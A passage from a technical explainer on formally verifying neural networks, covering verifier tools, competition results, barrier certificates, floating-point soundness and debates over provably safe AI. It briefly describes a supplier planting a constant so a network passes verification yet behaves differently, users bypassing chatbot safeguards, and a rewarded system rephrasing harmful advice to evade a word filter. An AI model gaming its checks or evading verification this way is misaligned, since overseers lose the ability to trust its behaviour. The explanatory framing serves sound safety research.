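3. With these states, y = x₁ + x₂, which is again at most 2. No choice is left, and the answer is unsat.

In larger networks, a learned clause can exclude many patterns that the search has not yet reached. NeuralSAT explores both sides of a split in parallel and shares learned clauses between them. It also solves small optimisation problems to check whether a neuron that looks unstable is always active or always inactive. Each neuron fixed this way leaves the search one fewer choice. If the network has few inputs, NeuralSAT splits the input ranges instead of the neurons.

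Both programs may still have to check 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons. Tighter bounds leave fewer neurons unstable and end branches earlier, but the proof that verification is NP-hard applies to these programs as much as to Reluplex.

### Cutting the inputs along a neuron's boundary

Splitting an input range is simpler than splitting a neuron, but it may never settle the neuron's state. In the network for max(x, y), the neuron changes state on the diagonal x = y. Any box with a corner at (1, 1) contains points on both sides of the diagonal, so the neuron stays unstable there. If the box covers the last p of the range of x and the last q of the range of y, the upper bound on the output is

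1 + pq/(p + q).

This bound is above 1 however small the box is, so splitting along x and y can never prove that the output is at most 1. Splitting can prove slightly weaker claims. For example, boxes narrower than 0.02 are enough to prove that the output stays below 1.01.

Hjort and Rezine split the input space along the diagonal x = y. The neuron is active on one side, where the output is y, and inactive on the other, where the output is x. Checking these two pieces is enough to prove the exact claim.

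Their tool, DCut, makes such a cut by changing coordinates so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut. A linear program finds the range of each new coordinate. DCut then propagates bounds in both the new and old coordinates, in that order, and keeps the tighter result for each neuron. In the example, the new coordinates alone give an upper bound of 1.5 on the active side, because a box in the rotated coordinates includes points outside the original region. Once DCut has determined that the neuron is active, propagation in the old coordinates gives a bound of 1.

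For a neuron in a deeper layer, the boundary is usually not a single hyperplane, and DCut has only lower and upper linear bounds on the neuron's sum. It therefore splits the region into up to three pieces. The neuron is active where the lower bound is at least 0 and inactive where the upper bound is at most 0. In the piece between these two, the neuron remains unstable, which is one reason the search may never end.

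Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, an older tool that splits one input at a time, on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Instances where DCut analysed fewer subproblems | 93.53% |
| Instances where DCut was faster | 11.58% |
| Proved subproblems in one instance of property 1 | 17,532 against 621,592 for ReluVal |
| Proved subproblems in one instance of property 3 | 64 against 33,000 for ReluVal |

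DCut was usually slower because it solves linear programs for every cut, although it finished in under ten seconds on about 91% of the instances. It takes its linear relaxation from Neurify, a successor of ReluVal, so the cuts may not explain the whole reduction. The comparison does not include alpha-beta-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Hjort and Rezine suggest using the cuts selectively, for properties where several inputs are strongly linked. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially, because each cut is guaranteed to settle only one neuron and can create three new subproblems.

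### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

For VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 30 benchmarks, which contained 3,618 queries about 553 networks. Tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one, and each benchmark counted equally toward the final score. Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT took the first four places. Vibecheck is new. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on a language model.

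The ranking depends partly on how many benchmarks a tool can read. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that looks for counterexamples and computes bounds but never branches. It came ninth, ahead of nnenum, a complete verifier for ReLU networks that was entered in only 12 of the benchmarks.

The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Being in the competition does not mean that anyone can verify a network, however. Duong and colleagues give success rates from their own test on the 2024 benchmarks, with a limit of 500 seconds per query. Several of the same benchmarks returned in 2026:

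| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 77.5% |
| CORA (images) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 43.9% |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict difficulty. The lattice networks are the largest in the table, but they have only two inputs, and the verifiers solved every query about them. On the CORA images, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT each found 24 proofs and 134 counterexamples, and left more than half of the queries unsolved. Image queries usually let each pixel vary only slightly around one given picture, which keeps many neurons stable but means that a proof covers only images close to that picture.

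The ACAS Xu row shows a large improvement over Reluplex, which needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove one of its properties and timed out on four networks. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, because Duong and colleagues used a much faster computer with a powerful GPU.

Across the twelve benchmarks tested, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 2,280 queries and NeuralSAT solved 2,277. However, the developers of alpha-beta-CROWN had adjusted an average of ten settings for each benchmark, and with its default settings it solved only 1,846. NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout, which matters to users whose networks are not competition benchmarks and so have no pre-tuned settings.

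### Bounding the gradient of a barrier network

These verifiers mostly check properties of a network's output. A barrier certificate also requires a condition on the product of the network's gradient and the system's dynamics. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend linear bounds to this case in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*.

They consider systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is a control input with a limited range. Their sign convention is the opposite of the one used earlier, so the region B ≥ 0 must contain only safe states. Wherever B ≥ 0, some allowed u must satisfy

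∇B · f + ∇B · g · u + B ≥ 0.

At the boundary, where B is 0, this means the controller can stop B from falling. Further inside, B may fall, but at a rate no greater than its current value. The controller can therefore keep any trajectory that starts in the region inside it. The check covers only a bounded set of states, so the region must also not touch the outer edge of that set.

To turn the condition into a linear one, the method bounds each part of it on a small region of states:

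1. Ordinary bound propagation gives lines for B.
2. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer. Each entry is a fixed weight times the slope of an activation function, so the method encloses the slope between two lines as well.
3. The product of two bounded quantities needs another relaxation. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and therefore pq ≥ p₀q + pq₀ − p₀q₀. The upper limits of p and q give a second inequality of this kind, and the method takes the average of the two. This is called McCormick relaxation, and it uses the same sort of facts as Z3's incremental linearization.
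4. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces f and g by linear functions, with a guaranteed limit on the error.

The result is a linear lower bound on the left-hand side of the condition. If this bound is never negative on the region, the condition holds there. Upper bounds can prove that the condition fails. If neither test succeeds, the verifier splits the region.

The regions are simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function on a simplex is smallest at one of the corners, and a simplex in n dimensions has only n + 1 corners. Vertovec and colleagues chose simplices because the barrier condition links several state variables, which makes cuts parallel to the axes less effective. They split each undecided simplex across its longest edge.

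For smooth functions such as tanh, the error of an interval bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the region, but the gap between the curve and a well-chosen line shrinks with the square of the width. If the condition holds with a margin of 0.01, regions about 0.1 wide may be enough with lines, while intervals would need regions about 0.01 wide. With four state variables, that means roughly 10⁴ regions instead of 10⁸, ignoring constant factors. Lines halve the exponent, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

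Vertovec and colleagues trained tanh networks for six systems and gave the same networks to dReal where possible. Among these systems, Barrier 2 has exponential and trigonometric terms, Barrier 3 has a cubic term, and Darboux has quadratic terms. Barrier 4 models an unmanned aircraft avoiding an obstacle.

| System | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Regions | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
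| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | Timeout |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timeout |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | Not applicable |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not applicable |

The new method certified the whole state space in all six cases. It was more than 300 times faster than dReal on each of the two systems that both could handle, partly because it computes bounds in batches on a GPU, which dReal cannot use. The GPU was a 6 GB GTX 1060, an old consumer model, so a newer one would probably widen the gap. dReal has no result for the last two systems because the comparison tools do not handle the choice of a control input.

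A larger network mainly increases the time needed to check each region. The Darboux network has about 16 times as many weights between its hidden layers as the Barrier 2 network, and each of its regions took about 14 times as long. Additional state variables increase the number of regions. Cart-Pole has the same hidden layers as Barrier 2 but two more state variables, and it needed about 2,100 times as many regions. The systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, but it is consistent with exponential growth. None of the systems has more than four state variables.

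In the Darboux example, the verifier produced its smallest regions where B or the barrier condition is close to 0. If the condition holds with no margin at some point, the splitting may never end. In that case, dReal would stop and return delta-sat, which doesn't prove the condition either.

At least two of the printed formulas are unsound. When a neuron's sum can be either negative or positive, the paper uses the tangent of tanh at the lower end of the range as the lower line. For a range from −0.1 to 3, this tangent rises to about 2.97 at the upper end, where tanh is about 0.995. Using the smaller of tanh's slopes at the two ends for both the lower and upper lines would give valid bounds.

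The other formula is meant to give a lower bound on the control term ∇B · g · u for the best choice of u. It multiplies the lower bound on ∇B · g by each limit of u and takes the larger product. If ∇B · g lies between −1 and 1 and u lies between −½ and ½, the result is ½. But where ∇B · g is 0, the control term is 0 for every u, so ½ is not a lower bound. A valid formula would multiply a negative limit of u by the upper bound on ∇B · g. This error affects only 2D-Control and Cart-Pole, the two systems with a control input. The published results come from the program, so they are in doubt only if the program contains the same formulas.

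### Barrier networks with corners

A ReLU network has no gradient where two linear pieces meet, so the usual barrier condition is undefined at those points. Some methods assume the ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1 at its corner. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that this assumption is not rigorous, and prove a condition that avoids it.

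Let h be the network's output and let h ≥ 0 be the region that trajectories must not leave. On each linear piece, h has a fixed gradient w. The region is invariant if and only if

w · f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary point of every piece that the boundary h = 0 crosses. Pieces that the boundary meets only along a complete face also count, but pieces that it touches only at a corner or a smaller edge do not.

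The running example, extended to the whole plane, can serve as a small certificate with h = 1 − y. Let the system be dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = −x₂.

| Linear piece | Boundary | Gradient w | w · f on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons active | x₁ = ½ | (−2, 0) | 1 |
| Only the first active | x₁ + x₂ = 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Only the second active | x₁ − x₂ = 1 | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Neither active | None, since h = 1 | (0, 0) | No check needed |

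All three values are positive, so no trajectory leaves the region. The boundary's corners at (½, ½) and (½, −½) don't need separate checks.

An earlier exact method, by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, also examined every combination of pieces that meet on the boundary. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of pieces, and the new method avoids this growth by checking one piece at a time. Its condition is also necessary, so any violation proves that the certificate is wrong. According to Ren and colleagues, no earlier method could refute a ReLU barrier certificate.

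The algorithm uses interval bounds to find one piece that the boundary crosses, then follows the boundary from each piece to its neighbours. For each piece, it sends a separate query to an SMT solver or an optimiser. The network is linear within the piece, so the only nonlinear part of the query is the system f. But the number of pieces on the boundary can grow exponentially with the number of state variables or layers, and a nonlinear f can make each query hard. The method also works only for piecewise linear networks, which excludes smooth activation functions such as tanh.

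### Giving the solver smaller questions

SMT solvers can help verify networks that are too large for them to handle alone if they check only a small part of the proof. In LinSyn, a tool by Paulsen and Wang, dReal checks one activation function at a time, and bound propagation handles the rest of the network.

Verifiers normally rely on linear bounds that experts derive by hand for each type of activation function, but LinSyn needs only the function's formula. It fits a line to sampled points, which usually gives a tight and valid bound, and then uses dReal to search for a point where the function lies on the wrong side of the line. If dReal finds one, LinSyn moves the line outwards. A spurious delta-sat answer therefore only loosens the bound slightly. In Paulsen and Wang's experiments, LinSyn's output bounds were often two to five times tighter than those of existing tools.

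LinSyn discards the relations between neurons, so even the best linear bound for every neuron may leave the output bound too loose, in which case the verifier still has to branch. Operations that combine several unknowns, such as the products in some recurrent networks, also give dReal more variables to split.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) describes VerSAILLE, a method that splits the safety proof into one part about the controlled machine and one about the network. The first part uses a logic for systems that combine differential equations with discrete decisions. It establishes a control envelope, which is a set of permitted actions for each state, and proves that any controller that stays within the envelope keeps the system safe for unlimited time. In the second part, a network verifier proves that the network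 always chooses a permitted action.

A car approaching a wall shows what such an envelope looks like. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed, b the deceleration under full braking, and T the time between decisions. Full braking is always permitted. An acceleration a ≥ 0 is permitted only if the car can still stop after keeping it up for the time T:

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d.

For example, with v = 10 m/s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and T = 1 s, the car travels 11 metres before the next decision and then needs 14.4 metres to stop. The network may choose this acceleration only if the wall is at least 25.4 metres away. The verifier searches for a distance and speed at which the car can still stop but the network's choice breaks the rule.

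This query contains one copy of the network and no differential equation, so it avoids the multiplication of activation patterns that occurs with every time step when the user unrolls the control loop. However, someone must first find and prove an envelope. The method can also reject a safe network, because a controller may take an action outside the envelope and still avoid the wall.

The rule for the car contains squares and products, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second tool, Mosaic, which breaks a polynomial query into linear ones for an ordinary network verifier and reasons exactly about any regions where a violation still seems possible. Mosaic is complete for piecewise linear networks. Using both tools, they proved that networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft are safe for unlimited time in some scenarios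 and mapped the regions with counterexamples in others.

Standard tools are also starting to support nonlinear conditions. The format that Ladner and colleagues adopted for the 2026 competition allows them, and one new benchmark has 50 nonlinear queries about adaptive cruise control. Each query to the network can still take time exponential in the number of unstable neurons, and polynomial conditions add further cases.

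## What an unsat answer guarantees about a deployed model

An unsat answer means that a particular formula has no solution. To conclude from it that a deployed system is safe, an engineer has to accept four premises:

- The solver made no mistake.
- The formula describes the network as it actually runs.
- The formula's model of the environment covers everything the system will meet.
- The property in the formula is what people mean by safety.

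Better software can do a lot to secure the first two. The other two depend on knowledge of the world, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can establish them for advanced AI systems.

### Mistakes in the solver

dReal relies on library functions to calculate sines and exponentials. While building it, Gao and colleagues found that the C library in Ubuntu 12.10 could return a value above 10⁵³ for sin(−2.437592) when set to round upwards. The true value is about −0.65. As an upper bound, such a number is useless but harmless, because the sine does lie below it. An upper bound that is too low would be dangerous, because the solver could then discard a box that contains a solution and wrongly return unsat. The library's exponential and trigonometric functions contained serious errors, which according to Gao and colleagues led to bugs in every constraint solver that used it.

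A user can check a sat answer by substituting the solution into the formula. An unsat answer comes with nothing to substitute, so Gao and colleagues made dReal produce a proof that a separate program can check. The proof is a tree that records how the solver split and pruned the initial box, and it relies on two kinds of basic fact:

- two smaller boxes together cover a given box;
- the constraints cannot all hold anywhere in a given box.

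The checker uses two rules to combine these facts. If neither of two boxes contains a solution, their union contains none, and if a box contains no solution, no part of it contains one.

In the small run described earlier, with the constraints y = x and y = x², one basic fact is that no solution has x in [1.7, 2] and y in [1, 2]. The checker confirms this with simple interval arithmetic, without repeating the solver's search. It calculates that y − x² lies in [−3, −0.89] on this box, which excludes 0. If the checker cannot confirm a fact, it splits the box and has dReal produce a more detailed proof for each half.

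Gao and colleagues tested this on 916 formulas from Flyspeck, a project to verify the proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of equal spheres. With δ = 0.001 and a limit of five minutes, dReal returned unsat for 107 formulas, and the checker confirmed 72 of those answers. The length of a proof did not determine how hard it was to check:

| Lines in the proof | Solving time | Result of the check |
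|---|---|---|
| 2,145,155 | 1.74 s | Confirmed in 204 s |
| 711 | 0.14 s | Confirmed in 21 s |
| 11 | 0.01 s | Unconfirmed after 300 s and 8,191 subproblems |

A short proof can contain a single fact that dReal established with powerful numerical methods but that simple interval arithmetic can confirm only on very small boxes. The unconfirmed answers may well be correct, but the user has to trust dReal. For the 72 confirmed answers, the user has to trust only the checker, which has its own arithmetic. Building the checker into a proof assistant would reduce this dependence further, but Gao and colleagues left that to later work.

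### Wrong answers from neural network verifiers

Most neural network verifiers use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to the nearest available number, so the rounded result can fall on the wrong side of a true bound. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Tsao and Talbot looked for wrong answers on nine queries from SAT-ReLU, a benchmark designed to test whether verifiers are correct. Each network has one hidden layer. They gave each verifier five minutes per query and switched off "attacks", the quick searches for a counterexample that many tools run first.

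| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Undecided or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All five wrong answers were unsat for a network that has a counterexample, an error that a sound verifier cannot make. In the 2025 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN ran with the attacks enabled and made no mistakes on this benchmark. An attack that finds a counterexample stops the verifier before it can produce a false proof. If the attack misses the counterexample, the verifier can still produce a false proof, so good competition results do not show that the proof procedure itself is sound.

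Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, but they don't trace any of them to a specific rounding error, and an ordinary programming bug could have the same effect. The evidence for rounding is strongest for PyRAT. Its CPU version controls the direction of rounding, but its GPU version uses PyTorch, which doesn't allow this. Only the GPU version gave wrong answers, on two queries, but the CPU version timed out on both, so its results don't show that controlling the rounding would have produced the right answers.

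They also tested Gurobi, the linear and integer programming software that some verifiers call, on six equations with sines and cosines. Three of the six numbers in its solution fell outside the guaranteed intervals from IBEX, the interval library that dReal uses. The differences were at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The test confirms that Gurobi's solutions are approximate, but it doesn't show that such a small error would change the answer to a verification query.

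Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, runs interval arithmetic with outward rounding on a GPU. It propagates intervals forwards and backwards through the network and splits only the inputs. It also runs the network at the midpoint of each box, and returns sat if the output there violates the property. JET sets aside any box at most 10⁻⁶ wide that it cannot exclude, and returns unsat only if no such boxes remain at the end.

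JET gave no wrong answers, but it settled only two queries, both as sat, so the experiment contains no safety proof by JET. Tsao and Talbot suggest two reasons for this. JET breaks each weighted sum into operations on three variables, which makes the formula much longer, and plain intervals lose the relations between neurons. A sound GPU version of linear bound propagation might therefore be more useful in practice.

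### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Even a perfect solver can prove a property that the deployed network doesn't have if the formula treats the network's numbers as real numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly larger result than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A GPU can add the terms of a sum in a different order from a CPU, so the same weights can define slightly different functions on different machines.

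A tiny network shows how a valid proof can fail:

h = ReLU(x + 100,000,000), y = h − 100,000,000, with x in [0.5, 1].

Over the real numbers, y equals x, so y is always at least 0.5. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding x to 100,000,000 changes nothing and the computer returns y = 0 for every input. Training would rarely produce such an extreme constant, but a dishonest supplier could include one so that a network passes verification and then behaves differently in use.

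This error is separate from rounding inside the verifier. A solver using exact fractions would still prove y ≥ 0.5, because the formula describes exact arithmetic. Linear bound propagation would also cancel the two large constants and give the range [0.5, 1]. Forward interval arithmetic in single precision, with outward rounding, gives [0, 8] for y, which includes the computer's result. In general, such intervals contain the values computed in the actual run if they follow the same operations in the same order and at the same precision. The guarantee no longer holds if the solver rearranges the calculation or works backwards using the exact equations.

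Another remedy is to prove a slightly stronger claim than the one needed. In the running example, y never exceeds 2 over the real numbers, and single-precision rounding changes it by less than a millionth, so the computed y also stays below 2.5. A deeper network would need a proved limit on the accumulated rounding error and a safety margin larger than that limit. A solver can also treat every variable as a floating-point number, as Zitoun and colleagues did for C programs, but the largest program had fewer than 3,000 variables.

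In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) claims that conclusions based on real numbers are "completely irrelevant" to floating-point networks. The claim is too strong for a small controller with a wide safety margin, but it is more convincing for a model with billions of parameters, where the worst-case bound on accumulated rounding error could easily exceed any useful margin.

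Other changes between verification and deployment can also invalidate the guarantee. Storing the weights at lower precision or retraining the network produces a different function. The proof also has to cover any code that rescales the inputs or overrides the outputs.

### What a model of the environment can cover

Claims about physical systems also depend on equations for the physics. The cart-pole proofs by Scheibler and colleagues, for instance, apply only to the simulated pole. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. Their approach has three components:

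- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, relative to the world model.

In a query about a controller, the system's equations are the world model, the property is the specification, and the SMT solver is the verifier.

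Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because testers can miss serious failures. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using mathematical models, but bridge engineers also rely on measured material strengths and safety factors, and they do not prove that a bridge will stand.

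The quality of the world model limits the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where no world model is used, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. The image generator that Serrano and colleagues used to test a lane-position network would belong at this level. At level 4, engineers prove that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

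A guarantee can allow for some errors in the model. Suppose that at each step, if the model has been right so far, it has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. If the solver proves safety for n steps, the real system is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every 20 milliseconds takes 180,000 steps in an hour, so the probability that the system stays safe for that hour is at least about 84% with ε = 10⁻⁶ and about 99.98% with ε = 10⁻⁹. The solver cannot supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from observations, which brings back the uncertainty that the proof was supposed to remove.

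Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people, whose behaviour nobody can predict accurately, with a set of possible behaviours and no probabilities. In an SMT formula, this means adding a variable with a range. For example, a car's controller could be proved safe for every braking rate that the driver in front might choose. A wider range makes the model more trustworthy but the claim harder to prove. It can even make the claim false, since no moving car is safe if pedestrians may step out at any moment.

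### Is the world too complicated to model?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only reliable protection against AI systems more capable than people, since no intelligence can do what is provably impossible. They would require proofs of safety throughout society's infrastructure, including before drones could fly or DNA synthesis machines could operate.

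One argument for proving safety properties starts from the fact that a computer has finitely many states. If a safety property has no proof, some sequence of states must violate it, and a capable attacker may find that sequence. The argument is correct for a fully specified machine, although the shortest proof may be far too long to find. It does not cover attacks that the specification leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were correct, but they assumed that the machine always behaves as designed.

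Sceptics object that this gap is much wider outside computers. A proof applies to a formal description, and no complete set of rules exists for a living cell or a human society. Even with perfect rules, a proof about a particular person's body would need data about its present state that nobody can collect. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, writing that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not determine.

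Supporters reply that the laws of physics relevant to everyday life are known very precisely, and that each branch of engineering has reliable models built on them. They also point out that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify. This reply works well for locks, chips and other devices that people build, but less well for a device's effects on things that nobody designed, such as the human body.

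Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a plan needs only one route to succeed, and the system can correct its mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every route in advance. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

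Hatfield-Dodds accepts that the assumptions become explicit but doubts that this solves the problem. The developer has to convince others that the world model matches reality, which may be as hard as showing directly that the system is safe. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and examining each possibility.

In DNA synthesis, the difficulty of a safety proof depends on the exact claim. Hatfield-Dodds criticises the demand for a proof that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, which he thinks would require "a thousand years" of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If that means comparing each order with a list of forbidden sequences, the proof is much easier because it concerns only software and needs no model of the body. But whoever writes the list must still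 judge which sequences are dangerous, and the machine could make a dangerous sequence that is not on it.

### Whether the property means safety

A specification can be too strict, as it was for the 35 ACAS Xu networks whose counterexamples were acceptable. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the solver returns unsat and there is no counterexample to examine. For example, if a sorting program only has to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification.

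Contradictory assumptions cause the same problem. Suppose a user means to require a distance of at least 50,000 feet, but writes one constraint as "at least 55,000" and another as "at most 50,000". No input satisfies both, so the solver returns unsat for every property, including false ones. The user can detect this by removing the negated property and running the solver again. The remaining formula should be satisfiable.

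No such test can confirm that a specification matches what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

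A measurable substitute may work well until a system optimises for it. For example, a rule against a list of dangerous words would catch many harmful answers, but a system rewarded for complying could learn to give the same advice in other words. More capable systems therefore require more accurate specifications.

Specifying correct behavior for a whole system is sometimes easier than specifying it for one component. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" can be written as a condition on positions, but nobody has a formula for "this image shows a pedestrian". Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying safety at the system level when the components have no clear specification. The proof then needs a world model that relates the pedestrian's position to the camera image, so building that model involves part of the same difficulty of defining what a pedestrian looks like.

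### Writing verified code instead of deploying the network

Another option is to avoid having to verify the neural network. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes using powerful networks to discover new algorithms and write them as ordinary programs, with proofs that the programs meet a human-written specification. People would deploy only the programs. In the earlier paper, Tegmark and Omohundro explain why they expect this to reduce performance very little. Networks are useful for learning because small changes to their weights gradually improve the result, but once training has found a good algorithm, conventional code may run it just as efficiently.

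*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tests how well language models can write such programs. One task asks for a function that adds two numbers written as lists of bits. The specification requires the result to be a list of bits whose value equals the sum. The model writes the code and the proof, and a checker returns any errors. On most tasks, the model has five attempts.

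| Language | Success rate | How it checks the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | SMT solver |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 44% | SMT solver |
| Lean | 27% | Proof assistant |

The sets of tasks differ between languages, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. The rates come from models available in 2025 and probably understate what the best current models can do. On the separate, easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

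Tegmark emphasises that people don't need to read the long proofs, because a checker with only 300 lines of Python can confirm them. That checker is for MetaMath, a language for mathematical proofs. In Dafny, where the models did best, the evidence for a program is an SMT solver's unsat answer, so the user also has to trust a large solver.

The specifications remain a weak point. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the translated ones and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost conditions in translation, and others had never fully captured their descriptions. Formal checking cannot detect these errors because the trivial programs do meet the specifications.

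Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that such software can replace machine learning where machine learning works best. Conventional programs have never matched networks at recognising images or translating languages, and nobody has a full specification for either task. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn more of their knowledge into code, as a share of the total. He and Omohundro acknowledged in 2023 that a system might need human-level general intelligence to do this, and that some researchers think waiting until then would be too late.

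### Size and specification are separate obstacles

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition has 138 million parameters. Hatfield-Dodds calls a model with a few billion parameters "very small" but already far beyond the reach of verification tools. A model with three billion would have about 22 times as many parameters as that network, 800 times as many as the Tiny ImageNet network and 230,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

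Parameter counts understate the difference because the inputs matter too, as the lattice networks showed. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Fixing which neurons are active reduces the verification of a ReLU network to a linear program, but this doesn't work for language models because they also multiply internal values by each other and use exponentials.

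A solver fast enough to overcome all this would still need a property to check. Four claims show that either obstacle can occur without the other:

| Claim | Is there a formula for it? | Is the network small enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A collision avoidance network keeps one score below 1,500 in a given region | Yes | Yes |
| A small network reads every handwritten digit correctly | No, because nobody has defined which images are a "3" | Yes |
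| A language model never prints a given password, whatever the prompt | Yes | No |
| A language model never gives harmful advice | No | No |

Faster solvers could eventually make the password claim feasible to check, but they would not help with the handwritten digits. Some claims about large models are easy to prove but have little bearing on safety. For example, the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens always lie between 0 and 1, because its last step is designed to ensure this.

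Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest requiring an AI system to supply a proof with each action it recommends. The checker then examines the action instead of the network, so the network's size no longer matters. For a car approaching a wall, the proof could use the braking rule described earlier. For medical advice or a new molecule, someone would first have to write down what makes the action safe.
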